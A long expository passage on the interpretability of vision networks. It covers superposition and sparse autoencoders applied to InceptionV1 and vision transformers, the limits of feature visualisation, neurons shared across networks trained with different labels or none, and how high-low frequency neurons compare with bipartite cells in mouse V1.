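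The toy layer's three directions overlap so much that a curve of twice the usual strength would make A output 20 and activate the "car front" neuron. Directions can overlap less in a larger layer. A space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles to one another, but, as *Zoom In* notes, the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Module 3b has 480 neurons, and two random directions in a space of 480 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√480, or 0.05. Reading off one feature would then pick up only about 5% of the strength of another.

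*Toy Models of Superposition* describes small networks trained to store five features in two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. The networks stored only the two most important features when the features were usually present, but stored all five when the features were sparse enough. Five evenly spaced directions are 72° apart, so a feature of strength 1 adds cos 72° ≈ 0.31 to the reading of each of its two neighbours. A bias of −0.31 removes these false readings but also lowers the true one to 0.69. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the same trade-off for nonlinear decoders in general, which suppress small, rare interference but also shrink the real values.

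Trained networks seem to do something similar with cars. Module 4c of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and windows at the top. In the next layer, the network spreads this car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, so it mixes cars and dogs after having separated them. *Zoom In* suggests that this frees neurons for other uses and does little harm as long as cars and dogs don't appear together.

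However, a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that a layer has more features than neurons. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes that such neurons also arise when feature directions are at right angles to one another but don't line up with single neurons. For example, suppose neurons A and B have values before the ReLU of (8, 6) for a curve and (6, −8) for a cat face. A responds to both, even though there are as many neurons as features. The combination (8A + 6B)/10 gives 10 for the curve and 0 for the cat face.

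### When no single neuron carries the feature

The activations of a layer at one position in the image form a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A direction in this space corresponds to a weighted sum of the neurons' activations, and a single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0. *Zoom In* makes the speculative claim that features correspond to directions, some of which are single neurons.

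If a layer can represent a feature with a combination of neurons, the network can detect car fronts even if no single neuron does. In the toy layer with three features, neither neuron A nor neuron B detects car fronts, but their sum does when it exceeds a threshold. Failing to find a neuron for a feature is therefore poor evidence that the layer doesn't represent it. Similarly, finding a polysemantic neuron elsewhere in the layer doesn't show that a neuron such as 3b:379 responds to more than one feature, so each neuron has to be tested separately.

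The weaker claim is also more likely to hold by chance. With 480 neurons, a researcher can find a direction that splits almost any 400 images into two groups, even if the groups are random. So a proposed direction has to work on images that weren't used to find it, and it needs the same tests of causality and generality as a neuron. Researchers should also check whether neurons in the next layer respond to the direction, because otherwise it has no effect on the network's output.

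### How a sparse autoencoder is trained

Nobody can search all possible directions by hand, but a sparse autoencoder can learn a dictionary of them from a layer's activations. For a list of activations x, it computes

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ) and x̂ = b + Σ zᵢdᵢ.

Here dᵢ is a dictionary element (a direction), zᵢ says how strongly the element is active, eᵢ and cᵢ are the weights and bias that determine zᵢ, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The vision network's weights stay fixed while training adjusts the autoencoder to minimise

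loss = |x − x̂|² + λ Σ zᵢ|dᵢ|.

As in Olshausen and Field's formula, the two terms are a reconstruction error and a sparseness penalty. Without the factor |dᵢ|, which is the length of the element, training could avoid the penalty by making the zᵢ tiny and the elements long instead of using fewer elements. Other versions fix the length of every element or limit how many elements can be active at once.

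Sparse autoencoders differ from Olshausen and Field's algorithm mainly in using an encoder to find the coefficients in one step. According to *Position* (2025), early sparse autoencoders, trained directly on images, also learned edge-like elements.

In the toy layer, a dictionary with the elements (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) can reconstruct the activation (10, 10) perfectly in two ways. The penalty is λ × 20 with the curve and cat-face elements, and λ × 14.1 with the car-front element, whose length is 1.41. Minimising the penalty therefore gives "car front". If curves and cat faces rarely occur together, this is correct for most such patches but wrong for the few that contain both. A sparse autoencoder infers which features are present from the activations alone, on the assumption that few are present at once.

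### New elements in InceptionV1's early layers

Gorton trained sparse autoencoders on InceptionV1's first three convolutional layers and its first two modules, 3a and 3b. She took activations from ten positions in each ImageNet photograph, favouring positions with large activations because most positions, such as those in plain backgrounds, activate few neurons strongly. She trained each autoencoder on 5 billion activations, including many repeats. Their dictionaries had two to eight times as many elements as there were neurons.

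To interpret an element, she looked at a synthesised image and at photographs whose activations fell in each of ten equal intervals between zero and the element's maximum. One element in the second convolutional layer responds to a gradual change in brightness. Earlier attempts to classify the neuron that contributes most to this element had failed. The autoencoder split that neuron into elements for brightness gradients at several orientations, for colour contrast and for complex Gabor patterns.

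Neuron 3b:376 responds to boundaries, and more strongly to those with fur on one side. The autoencoder appears to split it into one element for boundaries in general and one for fur boundaries at the same orientation. If any boundary added 6 to the neuron's activation and fur added another 4, the neuron would output 10 for the outline of a dog and 6 for the outline of a cup, so it would fail a test of equal response across classes. The general boundary element would pass because its output would be the same for both outlines.

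For the curve elements, Gorton repeated the experiment with drawn curves of many orientations and radii. Some elements closely matched the ten known curve neurons, and others responded strongly at orientations where no neuron did. The close matches are some evidence that the known neurons don't mix curves with unrelated features, because a neuron that did would probably have been split into separate elements.

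The double-curve neuron 3b:359 split mainly into three elements, one for each curve and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more with a larger λ. The double-curve element's highest activation fell, while those of the single-curve elements rose. This fits her suspicion, but the experimenter chooses λ, and the result doesn't show which value best describes the network. Combining the two curves might serve a function in the network, as combining left-facing and right-facing dog heads does. Checking whether later neurons ever depend on the difference between the two curves would help to settle this.

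Gorton calls the work a very early report. She presents chosen examples and believes they reflect a general trend, but doesn't defend this systematically. The study also doesn't measure how the network's classifications change when an element is removed.

The autoencoders for 3a and 3b were also limited because each covered only one branch, the filters of a single size. In 3b this was the 5 × 5 branch, which has 96 of the module's 480 neurons. Gorton had expected each feature to stay within the branch that suited it best. When she later trained an autoencoder on all of 3b, even the elements most concentrated in the 5 × 5 branch had only about 80% of their positive weight there. Some had almost none there, and many were spread across branches. The earlier autoencoders would therefore have missed some features. Curve elements were among the most concentrated, so this affects them less than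 most.

### Low-level elements in newer networks

*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) extended the approach to three vision transformers, one trained on class labels, one on captions and one on unlabelled images. The researchers trained autoencoders on every layer and annotated about 6,600 elements by hand. They also rated 640 randomly chosen elements and neurons per layer without knowing which were which. In every layer, both they and 16 people from outside the field found the elements clearly easier to interpret than the neurons. Ratings were lowest in the middle layers, where some elements seemed to respond to things like the gap between two objects.

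Colours and lines were common in the early layers, and parts of objects in later ones. In the second layer of the transformer trained on class labels, the researchers found curve elements that each respond at a particular angle and together cover all angles. So curve detection at a range of orientations isn't limited to convolutional networks, though the researchers needed a dictionary to find it in these transformers. An element for L-shaped corners in the first layer responds only when the corner lies within one of the transformer's square patches, not when it is split between patches. This reflects a difference in architecture, since convolutional filters have no such fixed grid.

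An element can be easy to interpret without being important to the network, so the researchers built circuits from either elements or neurons and measured how much of the network's support for the correct class each circuit preserved. In the transformer trained on labels, circuits built from elements preserved 94% on average across circuit sizes, compared with 61% for circuits built from neurons. This makes it less likely that the elements are merely patterns that people find pleasing, although the test measured whole circuits and not the curve elements in particular.

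### How the dictionary depends on its size

The researchers had no agreed values for the number of elements or the degree of sparseness, so they tried a range of both. In *Sparse Autoencoders Bridge The Deep Learning Model and The Brain*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave their dictionaries 16 times as many elements as the layer has dimensions, twice the largest ratio that Gorton used. These choices affect what a dictionary contains, especially for a feature that varies continuously, like the orientation of a curve.

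Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on the simplest such feature, a set of points on a circle. Larger dictionaries divided the circle into more pieces, each with its own element, and each increase in size lowered the loss a little because the elements were closer together. If n elements are evenly spaced and only one is active at a time, the point farthest from any element is 180°/n away, and its reconstruction error is sin²(180°/n). That is 50% for four elements, 15% for eight and 1.7% for 24.

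A dictionary could use its elements to divide a common feature ever more finely instead of finding rarer ones. In one simulation by Michaud and colleagues, a single continuous feature took up so many elements that a dictionary of 100 million found only 3 million features. But when they trained autoencoders on points that varied in strength as well as angle, the loss stopped improving early and the feature wasn't divided this way. They don't settle which case describes real networks.

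For curves in InceptionV1, Fel and colleagues argue that the many separate elements are an artefact of the autoencoder rather than a property of the network. When they allowed a single block of elements up to 16 dimensions, it stayed active for curves at every orientation. The first three Fourier modes accounted for 89% of the variation in its output as the curve turned (59%, 18% and 12%). The second mode, which repeats twice per full turn, has the same value for a curve and its upside-down counterpart. Fel and colleagues use this to explain why some families of curve neurons respond to both.

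In a test on artificial data, blocks recovered 93–97% of the variance of each known feature, while an ordinary sparse autoencoder recovered only about 53%. But the test favored blocks, because the researchers had generated the data from the kind of structure that blocks are designed to find. Better evidence comes from DINOv3, a recent vision transformer trained without labels, where blocks described the activations in fewer bits than single elements did. The best blocks had two to four dimensions.

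An autoencoder starts from random weights, so two runs on the same activations can produce different dictionaries. Oversampling large activations, as Gorton did, also changes which features get an element. An element that appears in only one run or at one size is therefore weak evidence about the network. However, the ten curve neurons, the sparse autoencoders and the blocks are all evidence that layer 3b encodes the orientation of curves.

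### Synthesised images that mislead

Many interpretations of neurons and dictionary elements rely on feature visualisation. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) showed in *Don't trust your eyes* that it can fail completely. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 in which one neuron distinguishes photographs from synthesised images with 99.5% accuracy and switches a second neuron between two inputs. The second neuron copies a neuron that responds to feathers when the image is a photograph, and one that responds to doughnuts when the image is synthesised. Visualisation starts from noise and never reaches a natural photograph, so it produces a doughnut for the second neuron, even though that neuron responds to feathers in ordinary use.

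With such circuits throughout the last layer, they could swap the neurons' visualisations or turn them into the Mona Lisa, while InceptionV1's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In a ResNet-50, they made all 512 neurons of one layer produce nearly the same image without changing the network's accuracy. To do this, they added a component that has no effect at normal activations but controls the neuron's output at higher ones. This works because synthesised images usually activate a neuron much more strongly than any photograph does.

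These circuits were built deliberately, so they don't show that visualisations of ordinary networks are wrong. Geirhos and colleagues therefore also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They synthesised an image for each class output and compared the activations it produced in every earlier layer with those produced by photographs. They scaled similarity so that photographs of the same class scored 1 and photographs of different classes scored 0. The synthesised images scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the network, and their scores rose only in the last third. In the layers with scores near 0, a synthesised "cat" image and a photograph of a cat produced activations about as different as those produced by photographs of a pizza and a cat.

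They also proved that the images which activate a neuron most and least can't, in general, predict its response to other images. For example, consider two linear filters that each take two pixels, with values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The first has weights 3 and 0.1, and the second has weights 0.1 and 3. Both respond most strongly to two white pixels, with 3.1, and least to two black ones, with 0. But for a white pixel followed by a black one, the first outputs 3 and the second 0.1. The proof covers only what can be guaranteed without knowing more about the neuron, so it doesn't show how often visualisations of trained neurons mislead.

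The experiment on the unaltered network used class outputs, and its result may not apply to edge and curve neurons, which have far fewer layers before them. Researchers can read a first-layer neuron's weights directly. The curve neurons also responded as expected to photographs and drawn curves, so the case for them does not depend on synthesised images. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the method in this way, to explore what a neuron might respond to, with other evidence to confirm it.

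The same caution applies to claims that a neuron is polysemantic. *Zoom In* relies on visualisation to rule out a subtle feature shared by the cat faces and car fronts that activate 4e:55. A more direct test would be to edit photographs of both, removing the cats' whiskers or dulling the cars' shine, and see which changes lower the activation. The evidence for most of Gorton's new elements likewise comes from photographs and synthesised images, but she also tested the curve elements with drawn curves.

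## The same neurons in networks trained on other labels or none

The experiments described so far examined networks after training. Researchers can also change the class labels, train a new network and look for the same neurons in it. If a curve neuron forms only because it helps a network tell clocks from zebras, it should be missing from a network that never had to tell them apart. If it forms anyway, those labels weren't necessary for it to form.

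A neuron may appear in networks trained on different labels because the same feature is useful for both sets. Curves, for example, help a network recognise bridges and kitchens as well as clocks. Training without any labels rules out this explanation. The two networks may also have the same architecture or training photographs, and either could be why the neuron appears in both. In that case the labels would still be unnecessary, but the neuron might not form in a network with a different architecture or in one trained on X-ray images.

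ImageNet's photographs carry some information about class even without their labels, because the people who assembled the dataset chose them to fit a list of classes. In the ImageNet recognition challenge, 118 of the thousand classes are kinds of dog. A network trained without the labels still processes many photographs of dogs and could develop neurons that detect dogs.

Finding curve neurons in a network trained without labels makes it less likely that such neurons form because of class labels. It doesn't show that they respond to curves regardless of class, because such a network could still contain a neuron that responds to curves only on clocks. Testing this requires comparing a neuron's responses to the same curve in images of different classes.

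### Curve neurons in networks trained on objects and scenes

*Zoom In* uses the term "universality" for the claim that similar features, connected by similar circuits, form in different networks. Its examples are curve neurons and high-low frequency neurons, which respond to fine detail on one side of the receptive field and smooth areas on the other. High-low frequency neurons seem to help a network find the outline of an object against a blurred background. Both kinds occur in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG-19 and a version of ResNet-50. These networks have different architectures but learned from the same ImageNet labels, so comparing them provides little evidence about whether the neurons depend on those labels.

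Networks trained on Places365, where the labels are kinds of scene, also have curve neurons. Like the ones in InceptionV1, these neurons show combing, a preference for short lines perpendicular to the curve. This makes it more likely that they are the same kind of neuron, because unrelated neurons are unlikely to share that preference. But line neurons show combing too, so the shared combing may only mean that the networks build lines and curves in a similar way.

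*Zoom In* describes its evidence as anecdotal because it does not compare networks systematically. It also warns that two neurons can be highly correlated yet detect different things, such as the texture of fur and the body of a dog. The paper's preferred method is to characterise a feature separately in each network and then check that the same pattern of weights produces it. For curve neurons, this would mean repeating the tests with drawn curves and tracing the circuit in a network trained on scenes.

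### What returns when only the starting weights change

Networks can learn different neurons just because their training started from different random weights, so a neuron missing from a network trained on other labels may not be missing because of the labels. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) measured the effect of starting weights in *Convergent Learning*. They trained four networks with AlexNet's basic architecture on the same ImageNet labels, changing only the starting weights. The networks were almost equally accurate (58.65% to 58.84%). For each pair of networks, the researchers correlated every neuron in a layer with every neuron in the same layer of the other network, using activations from ImageNet's validation photographs.

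In the first layer, the correlation between a neuron and its best counterpart ranged from nearly 1 to about 0.3. The average correlation was highest in the first layer and lowest in the fourth. All five convolutional layers had some neurons with a close counterpart and some without. Li and colleagues got similar results using mutual information, which also captures relationships that correlation misses.

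A neuron in one network can lack a close counterpart in another even if both networks represent the same features. Li and colleagues suggest that one network might use six neurons to represent faces while the other uses five, which leaves one neuron without a partner. Curve neurons could also lack close counterparts if two networks each had ten of them spaced 36° apart, with one set rotated by 18° from the other. If the tuning curves were bell-shaped with a standard deviation of 20°, the highest correlation between neurons in different networks as the curve turns would be about 0.77, even though both networks would detect curves at every orientation.

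These results provide a baseline for experiments that change the labels. If 30% of a layer's neurons have no close counterpart after the labels change, but 25% have none when only the starting weights change, the labels account for little of the difference between the two networks.

### Moving early layers to new classes

Another approach is to reuse a network's early layers for classes it wasn't trained on. In *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (2014), Yosinski, Clune and colleagues randomly split ImageNet's thousand classes into two halves, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They copied the first n layers of network A into a new network, froze their weights, and trained the remaining layers on the classes in B. If the copied neurons are useful only for the classes in A, the new network should be less accurate than one trained entirely on B.

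The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell slightly when the researchers copied three layers and more when they copied four to seven. To test whether the neurons' dependence on A caused this loss, they repeated the procedure without changing the classes. They copied the first n layers of network B, froze them and retrained the remaining layers on B from new random weights.

Accuracy also fell in this control when Yosinski and colleagues copied three to six layers, with the largest losses at four and five. The copied neurons had been trained on the same classes, so being too specific to other classes can't explain the loss. Yosinski and colleagues attribute it to co-adaptation, meaning that neurons in neighbouring layers had developed together, and training couldn't find equally good later weights while the earlier ones were frozen. They conclude that co-adaptation accounts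 for most of the loss in layers three to five, and dependence on the original classes for most of it in layers six and seven. AlexNet's apparent circle neurons, Conv3-334 and Conv4-203, are in the first of these two groups of layers.

A random split leaves similar classes on both sides. For example, each half gets six or seven of ImageNet's 13 kinds of cat on average. The researchers therefore also split the classes into 551 man-made and 449 natural ones. Late layers are less useful when the new classes differ more from the old ones, and with seven layers copied, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points, compared with 8 for the random split.

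In a third experiment, Yosinski and colleagues froze random weights in the early layers instead of trained ones. Accuracy dropped quickly with one or two random layers and was close to chance with three or more. The architecture therefore doesn't explain why the trained early layers transferred so well. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of training, though, because the network with three random layers didn't learn, and the researchers suspect other settings would have helped.

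These experiments measure how useful whole layers are, not what single neurons do. A layer could transfer well even if a few of its neurons were useless for the new classes, or if its most useful neurons detected colours and textures instead of edges. The experiments show that a network trained on B can use neurons learned on A, but not that it would develop the same neurons itself.

### Random labels

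Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2020), in *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, trained networks on natural images with entirely random labels. Such a network can only memorise each image's label, since no feature makes one label more likely than another. When later trained on different images, these networks learned faster than networks that started from scratch. The advantage remained after the researchers accounted for simple effects such as the size of the weights.

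They attribute the benefit to the weights aligning with the principal components of the data, and show mathematically that this alignment happens in both convolutional and fully connected networks. They also find that later layers can specialise so much in the original task that this hides the benefit.

This is good evidence that weights take on structure from the images even when the labels are unrelated to them. It's weaker evidence about edge neurons in particular, because the principal components of natural image patches aren't localised the way edge filters are.

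### Matching neurons across networks

Networks trained on natural images usually learn Gabor-like filters and colour blobs in their first layer, with or without class labels. Yosinski and colleagues point out that these features are so common that researchers who find anything else there suspect badly chosen settings or a software bug.

In later layers it's harder to recognise a neuron from its weights. Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, therefore matched neurons by their activations. A "Rosetta Neuron" is a neuron whose activations correlate with those of a neuron in another network over many inputs. The method works as follows:

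- Run the same images through both networks and resize the activation maps to the same width and height.
- Correlate every neuron in one network with every neuron in the other, over all images and positions. The two neurons can be in different layers.
- Keep a pair only if each neuron is among the other's K closest matches, with K = 5.

Requiring the match to be mutual removes some false pairs. Suppose network A has neurons for dog faces and for fur, while network B has only a fur neuron. With K = 1, A's dog-face neuron might match B's fur neuron best, but B's fur neuron matches A's fur neuron best, so the method drops the false pair. If A had no fur neuron, however, the false pair could remain, which is the problem *Zoom In* warned about.

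The researchers compared five networks that take images as input with three that generate them. In the full comparison, a neuron in the generating network needed a match in each of the other five. Four of these five learned without class labels, and together they vary the objective, the photographs and the architecture:

| Network | What it learned from | Photographs | Architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
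| ResNet-50 | Class labels | ImageNet | Convolutional |
| DINO ResNet-50 | Different views of the same image | ImageNet | Convolutional |
| CLIP ResNet-50 | Captions | Images from the web | Convolutional |
| DINO transformer | Different views of the same image | ImageNet | Transformer |
| MAE | Filling in hidden patches | ImageNet | Transformer |

The first two rows best isolate the effect of the labels, because these networks share the same basic architecture and training dataset. The other rows make it less likely that a shared architecture or shared photographs explain the matches.

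Each dataset and set of networks typically yielded about 50 shared concepts. These included parts of objects, such as heads and hands, but also contours, shading and colours. To interpret a match, the researchers adjusted the generating network's input until the activation map of one of that network's neurons resembled that of the matched neuron, then looked at the resulting images. One match could have meant either "hat" or "red", and the images suggested red.

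The ImageNet examples in the paper are lists of matches for single classes, including tench (a fish), briard (a dog) and church. Within one class, two neurons can't correlate merely because both prefer that class, so a match between contour neurons must reflect something that varies between or within the pictures. The lists don't show whether these neurons respond equally to pictures of fish and churches, but checking whether the same neurons match in both classes would begin to test this.

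The researchers named the concepts by looking at examples, without the controlled stimuli that others used on InceptionV1's curve neurons. One match they found may be spurious. Two neurons that seemed to detect dogs' tongues both fired where the tongue would be in a picture that showed no tongue. The study is good evidence that neurons for contours form with or without class labels, but the researchers don't report neurons for curves or circles.

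### Shared neurons in larger networks

In June 2026, three of the same researchers and a new co-author applied the method to much larger networks. The vision part of *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* covers transformers with about 80 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers counted the neurons inside each block, which apply the same weights at every position, as a convolutional filter does. This time they used K = 1, so two neurons matched only if each was the other's best match.

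They matched image generators with three networks trained without class labels: OpenCLIP, which learned from captions, and DINOv2 and Pixio, which learned from images alone. The inputs were 50,000 generated pictures, spread evenly over ImageNet's classes. In a check on two networks, generated pictures produced about 93% as many matches as real photographs, and most of the matches were the same.

The number of Rosetta Neurons, R, grew with the total number of neurons, N, according to a power law:

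R = c · Nᵅ, with α between about 0.5 and 0.7.

Over the range in the study, N rises from about 40,000 to 600,000, a factor of 15. With α = 0.6, the number of matched neurons, R, grows only about fivefold, so the share of neurons with a match falls to about a third of its original value.

Best matches can also occur by chance. If the correlations were independent random numbers, about half the neurons in two equally large networks would have a mutual best match. Real correlations aren't independent, so the researchers ran the procedure on untrained networks and found very few matches and no systematic growth with size. The trend also disappeared in trained networks when the two networks' inputs no longer corresponded. The growth therefore can't be explained by the method or the architecture alone.

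The researchers explain the power law by superposition. They assume that a network has limited capacity for giving features their own neurons, and that the importance of the feature ranked r is proportional to r^(−β), with β > 1. If s_r measures how well one neuron isolates that feature, the network's problem is to maximise

Σ r^(−β) · log(1 + s_r), with Σ s_r limited to a multiple of N.

The logarithm means that isolating a feature further brings less and less benefit. At the optimum, extra capacity must bring the same benefit for every feature that receives any, which gives

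s_r = (r₀/r)^β − 1 up to a cutoff rank r₀, and s_r = 0 beyond it.

With β = 2 and a cutoff of 10, the top feature scores 99 and the total is about 145. Doubling the cutoff to 20 raises the top score to 399 and the total to about 618. Isolating twice as many features takes more than four times the capacity because much of the extra capacity goes to features the network had already isolated. In general, the number of well-isolated features grows as N^(1/β), so exponents of 0.5 to 0.7 correspond to β between 2 and about 1.4.

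β can be chosen to give any exponent below 1, so the fit to the power law is only a weak test of this explanation. The explanation also predicts that Rosetta Neurons become more selective as networks grow, while the rest remain mixtures. Consistent with this, the share of Rosetta Neurons that a vision-language model judged to respond to a single feature rose with network size, while the share of other neurons judged this way fell. In a separate check, the vision-language model predicted with 79% accuracy which of ten new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50% for guessing.

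If the model is right, edges might be among the first features to get their own neurons, since they are common and useful for many tasks. The study doesn't test this, because it doesn't count matches for edges or curves separately. Rosetta Neurons also occurred at many depths, not just in the early layers, so many of them probably detect more complex features. The pictures cover all of ImageNet's classes, so some neurons may match partly because they respond most strongly to the same classes.

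DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, is an exception to this pattern, since its number of Rosetta Neurons didn't rise steadily with size. Its training adds a constraint that keeps some properties of its intermediate activations close to their values from earlier in training, and the researchers suspect that this changes how features are distributed over neurons. Both networks learn without class labels, so whether a feature ends up in a single, recurring neuron seems to depend on other details of training.

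## How the network neurons compare with cells in the brain

Researchers have also looked for the same detectors in animals. Mice never learn from class labels, so if they have cells like the neurons of a network trained on labels, such cells can develop without labels. But a network neuron can resemble a brain cell in its tuning, in the computation it performs, or in the reason it exists, and each kind of resemblance needs separate evidence.

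A network neuron and a brain cell have similar tuning if both respond strongly to the same stimuli and weakly to the same others. An experimenter can test this by showing the same images to both and comparing the responses. But even identical tuning curves don't establish a similar computation. Suppose a vertical, a diagonal and a horizontal bar excite one cell by 10, 4 and 0. The same bars excite a second cell by 10, 8 and 6 but also inhibit it by 0, 4 and 6, so both cells respond with 10, 4 and 0. If the experimenter blocks the inhibition, only the second cell's responses change, to 10, 8 and 6. Evidence about computation therefore comes from tracing a cell's connections, recording from its inputs or interfering with them.

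A detector has a similar cause in the network and the brain if it forms in both for the same reason, such as the abundance of edges in natural scenes. Researchers can test this by removing the supposed cause and seeing whether the detector still forms. This takes another training run for a network, but it's much harder for an animal, because evolution shaped part of the visual system and can't be rerun.

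Most known resemblances concern tuning. Researchers usually found them by searching networks for something physiologists had already described, such as Gabor-like edge filters or V4's preference for convex boundaries. Networks have thousands of neurons, so some will match by chance. A match is more impressive when researchers describe the detector in a network first and others then find it in a brain.

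### Neurons for a change from fine to coarse detail

The best candidates for comparison with brain cells are the fifteen high-low frequency neurons in module 3a of InceptionV1, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other. Spatial frequency is the number of light-dark cycles per unit of distance, so a fine texture has a high spatial frequency and a blurred area has a low one. According to *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021), the researchers who catalogued the network's early layers had not expected to find anything like these neurons.

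The researchers tested these neurons much as they had tested the curve neurons. Every synthesised image showed the contrast in frequency, even with a term that rewarded diversity among the images. The researchers then drew patterns with a different frequency on each side, rotated them and varied the ratio of the two frequencies. Each neuron responded to a limited range of orientations, and together the fifteen neurons covered the full 360°.

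The photographs that most strongly activated one of the neurons came from unrelated classes. They included a microphone's mesh, a hummingbird's head feathers and the rubber dots on a laptop's pointing stick. Many showed a sharp object against a blurred background, but one showed the brushed metal of an MP3 player next to its shiny screen, so a change in spatial frequency can activate the neuron even within a single object.

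The weights show how the network produces this tuning. The main inputs to the fifteen neurons fall into two groups, one for high frequencies in general and one for low frequencies in general, and both groups mostly ignore orientation. If H and L are the activations of the two groups on each side of a patch, a simplified version of one neuron computes

max(0, H_left − L_left + L_right − H_right).

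If each input is 1 when its frequency is present and 0 otherwise, the neuron outputs 2 for fine detail on the left and coarse detail on the right, and 0 for the reverse. It also outputs 0 for a uniform texture, because the terms cancel. Neurons for other orientations combine the same two groups in a different spatial arrangement.

The high-low frequency neurons mainly help the next module detect the boundaries of objects. Of the 20 neurons in that module with the largest weights from them, eight help detect boundaries. One of these, 3b:345, detects vertical boundaries and has positive weights both from neurons that respond most strongly to fine detail on the left and from those that respond most strongly to it on the right. It also receives input from neurons that detect edges and colour contrasts. Similar families occur in other networks at about the same depth, 29% to 33% of the way through,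 and an AlexNet trained on scenes has some neurons that may belong to such a family.

*Artiphysiology reveals visual preferences underlying V4-like blur selectivity*, by Entezari and Bair, had already described similar neurons in AlexNet in December 2019. Entezari and Bair started from a study of macaques in which some V4 cells responded best to moderately blurred shapes. They showed AlexNet the drawn shapes from the V4 experiments at seven levels of blur, then looked at the photographs that activated each neuron most and least.

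Entezari and Bair classed 36 of the 256 neurons in the second layer, by eye, as responding mainly to a boundary between a sharp area and a blurred one. Tests with blurred shapes had missed most of these neurons, because blurring a whole shape can raise the response to one side of the receptive field while lowering the response to the other. They predicted that the visual cortex might contain such cells too.

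The prediction was only partly new. Entezari and Bair cite 1998 work by Mareschal and Baker on cells in the cat's visual cortex that respond to boundaries between textures, even when the textures are equally bright. The network studies added the more specific idea of a cell tuned to a change in spatial frequency.

### Two-part cells in the mouse

An awake animal can look at only a few thousand images in an experiment, far too few to search for an unexpected preference. Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, therefore built a stand-in for each cell and searched with that:

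- On the first day, they showed 5,100 ImageNet photographs to each awake mouse while recording from V1 with a microscope that measures calcium, which rises in a cell when it fires.
- Overnight, they trained convolutional networks to predict each cell's responses. Across 33,714 cells in 14 mice, the median correlation between predicted and actual responses to new photographs was 0.71, after correction for noise.
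- They used these networks to synthesise the most exciting image for a cell, along with 20 "varied" images. These differed from one another as much as possible, but each had a predicted response of at least 85% of the maximum.
- On the second day, they showed the images to the same cells.

In 500 cells from eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the most exciting image. The model had predicted 85%, a small but statistically significant overestimate. The varied images still produced much stronger responses than control images, even though the controls were closer to the most exciting image in their pixel values. In a test of 318 cells, randomly altered copies of the most exciting image produced only 55% of the response to the varied images, and patches of natural photographs produced 63%.

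Ding and colleagues chose the 500 cells from those whose synthesised images varied most. They also tested cells drawn at random from the roughly 79% that responded reliably and were predicted well by the model, and report that the findings held for these cells too.

For many cells, the varied images had two parts. In one part of the receptive field, the fixed subfield, the cell needed a particular pattern in a particular place. In the other, the variable subfield, it responded to any patch of a particular texture, as a complex cell responds to stripes at any phase. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance.

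The researchers tested this description by building new images that combined the fixed pattern with random crops of the texture. These images produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, compared with 31% for images made as if the whole receptive field tolerated shifts. Electrode recordings showed a similar degree of invariance, so the two-part structure is unlikely to come from the imaging method. The stand-in is a convolutional network, so its own biases might have shaped the images, but a different architecture produced similar images, and the real cells responded to them.

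### Mouse cells that prefer a border between two patterns

The two subfields also preferred different spatial frequencies. In a random sample of 1,200 cells from six mice, about 77% preferred a higher frequency in the variable subfield than in the fixed one, and about 5% showed the reverse pattern. This suggested that the cells might respond to the borders of objects, where texture often changes.

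Ding and colleagues tested this on the stand-ins with over a million crops from bird photographs in which people had outlined the bird. For 51% of the cells, the border between bird and background matched the border between the subfields better in the crops that excited the cell most than in random crops, and for 5% it matched worse.

The researchers then replaced each bird and its background with striped patterns (gratings) of various frequencies and orientations. For 99.1% of the V1 cells, the most exciting crop contained a border. The two sides of the border differed only in frequency for 39.2% of the cells, only in orientation for 21.6%, and in both for 38.3%. By contrast, 83% of simulated simple cells and 75% of simulated complex cells, the two classical kinds, preferred a single unbroken grating.

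Ding and colleagues' results are good evidence that the textbook description of V1 as a bank of edge and stripe detectors leaves out much of what mouse cells prefer. Only a small subset of the cells had varied images like those of a complex cell. But the 99.1% figure comes from the model and counts only the single best crop for each cell. The test also compared unbroken gratings with borders between gratings, so it doesn't show how a plain border between a light area and a dark one would rank for the same cells. Ding and colleagues add that the work would have to be repeated in other species, since V1 in primates is organised differently in important ways.

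### How close the two detectors are

In their discussion, Ding and colleagues write that the mouse cells' two-part structure "closely parallels" the high-low frequency neurons of artificial networks. They suggest that both may serve to detect boundaries. The published descriptions agree on the contrast in frequency, but they differ in other respects:

| Property | High-low frequency neurons in InceptionV1 | Bipartite cells in mouse V1 |
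|---|---|---|
| How common | 15 of the 256 neurons in module 3a | About 77% of sampled cells prefer higher frequencies in the variable subfield |
| Side with fine detail | Accepts high frequencies in general | Prefers a particular texture, in any position |
| Side with coarse detail | Accepts low frequencies in general | Needs a particular pattern in a fixed position |
| Inputs | Two groups of earlier neurons, traced through the weights | Unknown |

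The network neurons and the brain cells are more alike on the side with fine detail. When Ding and colleagues blanked out the variable subfield of a cell's most exciting image, the cell's response fell to 33% of its usual level. When they instead filled that subfield with a texture from another cell's images, the response was still 74% of its usual level. The response therefore seems to depend more on having some texture on that side than on having the cell's preferred one.

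The comparison is weaker on the other side. The cell's response fell to 55% when random patches of photographs replaced the fixed pattern, whereas the network neurons respond to low frequencies on that side without requiring one pattern. The cell may combine a fairly ordinary simple-cell field on one side with a texture detector on the other, rather than compare two frequencies.

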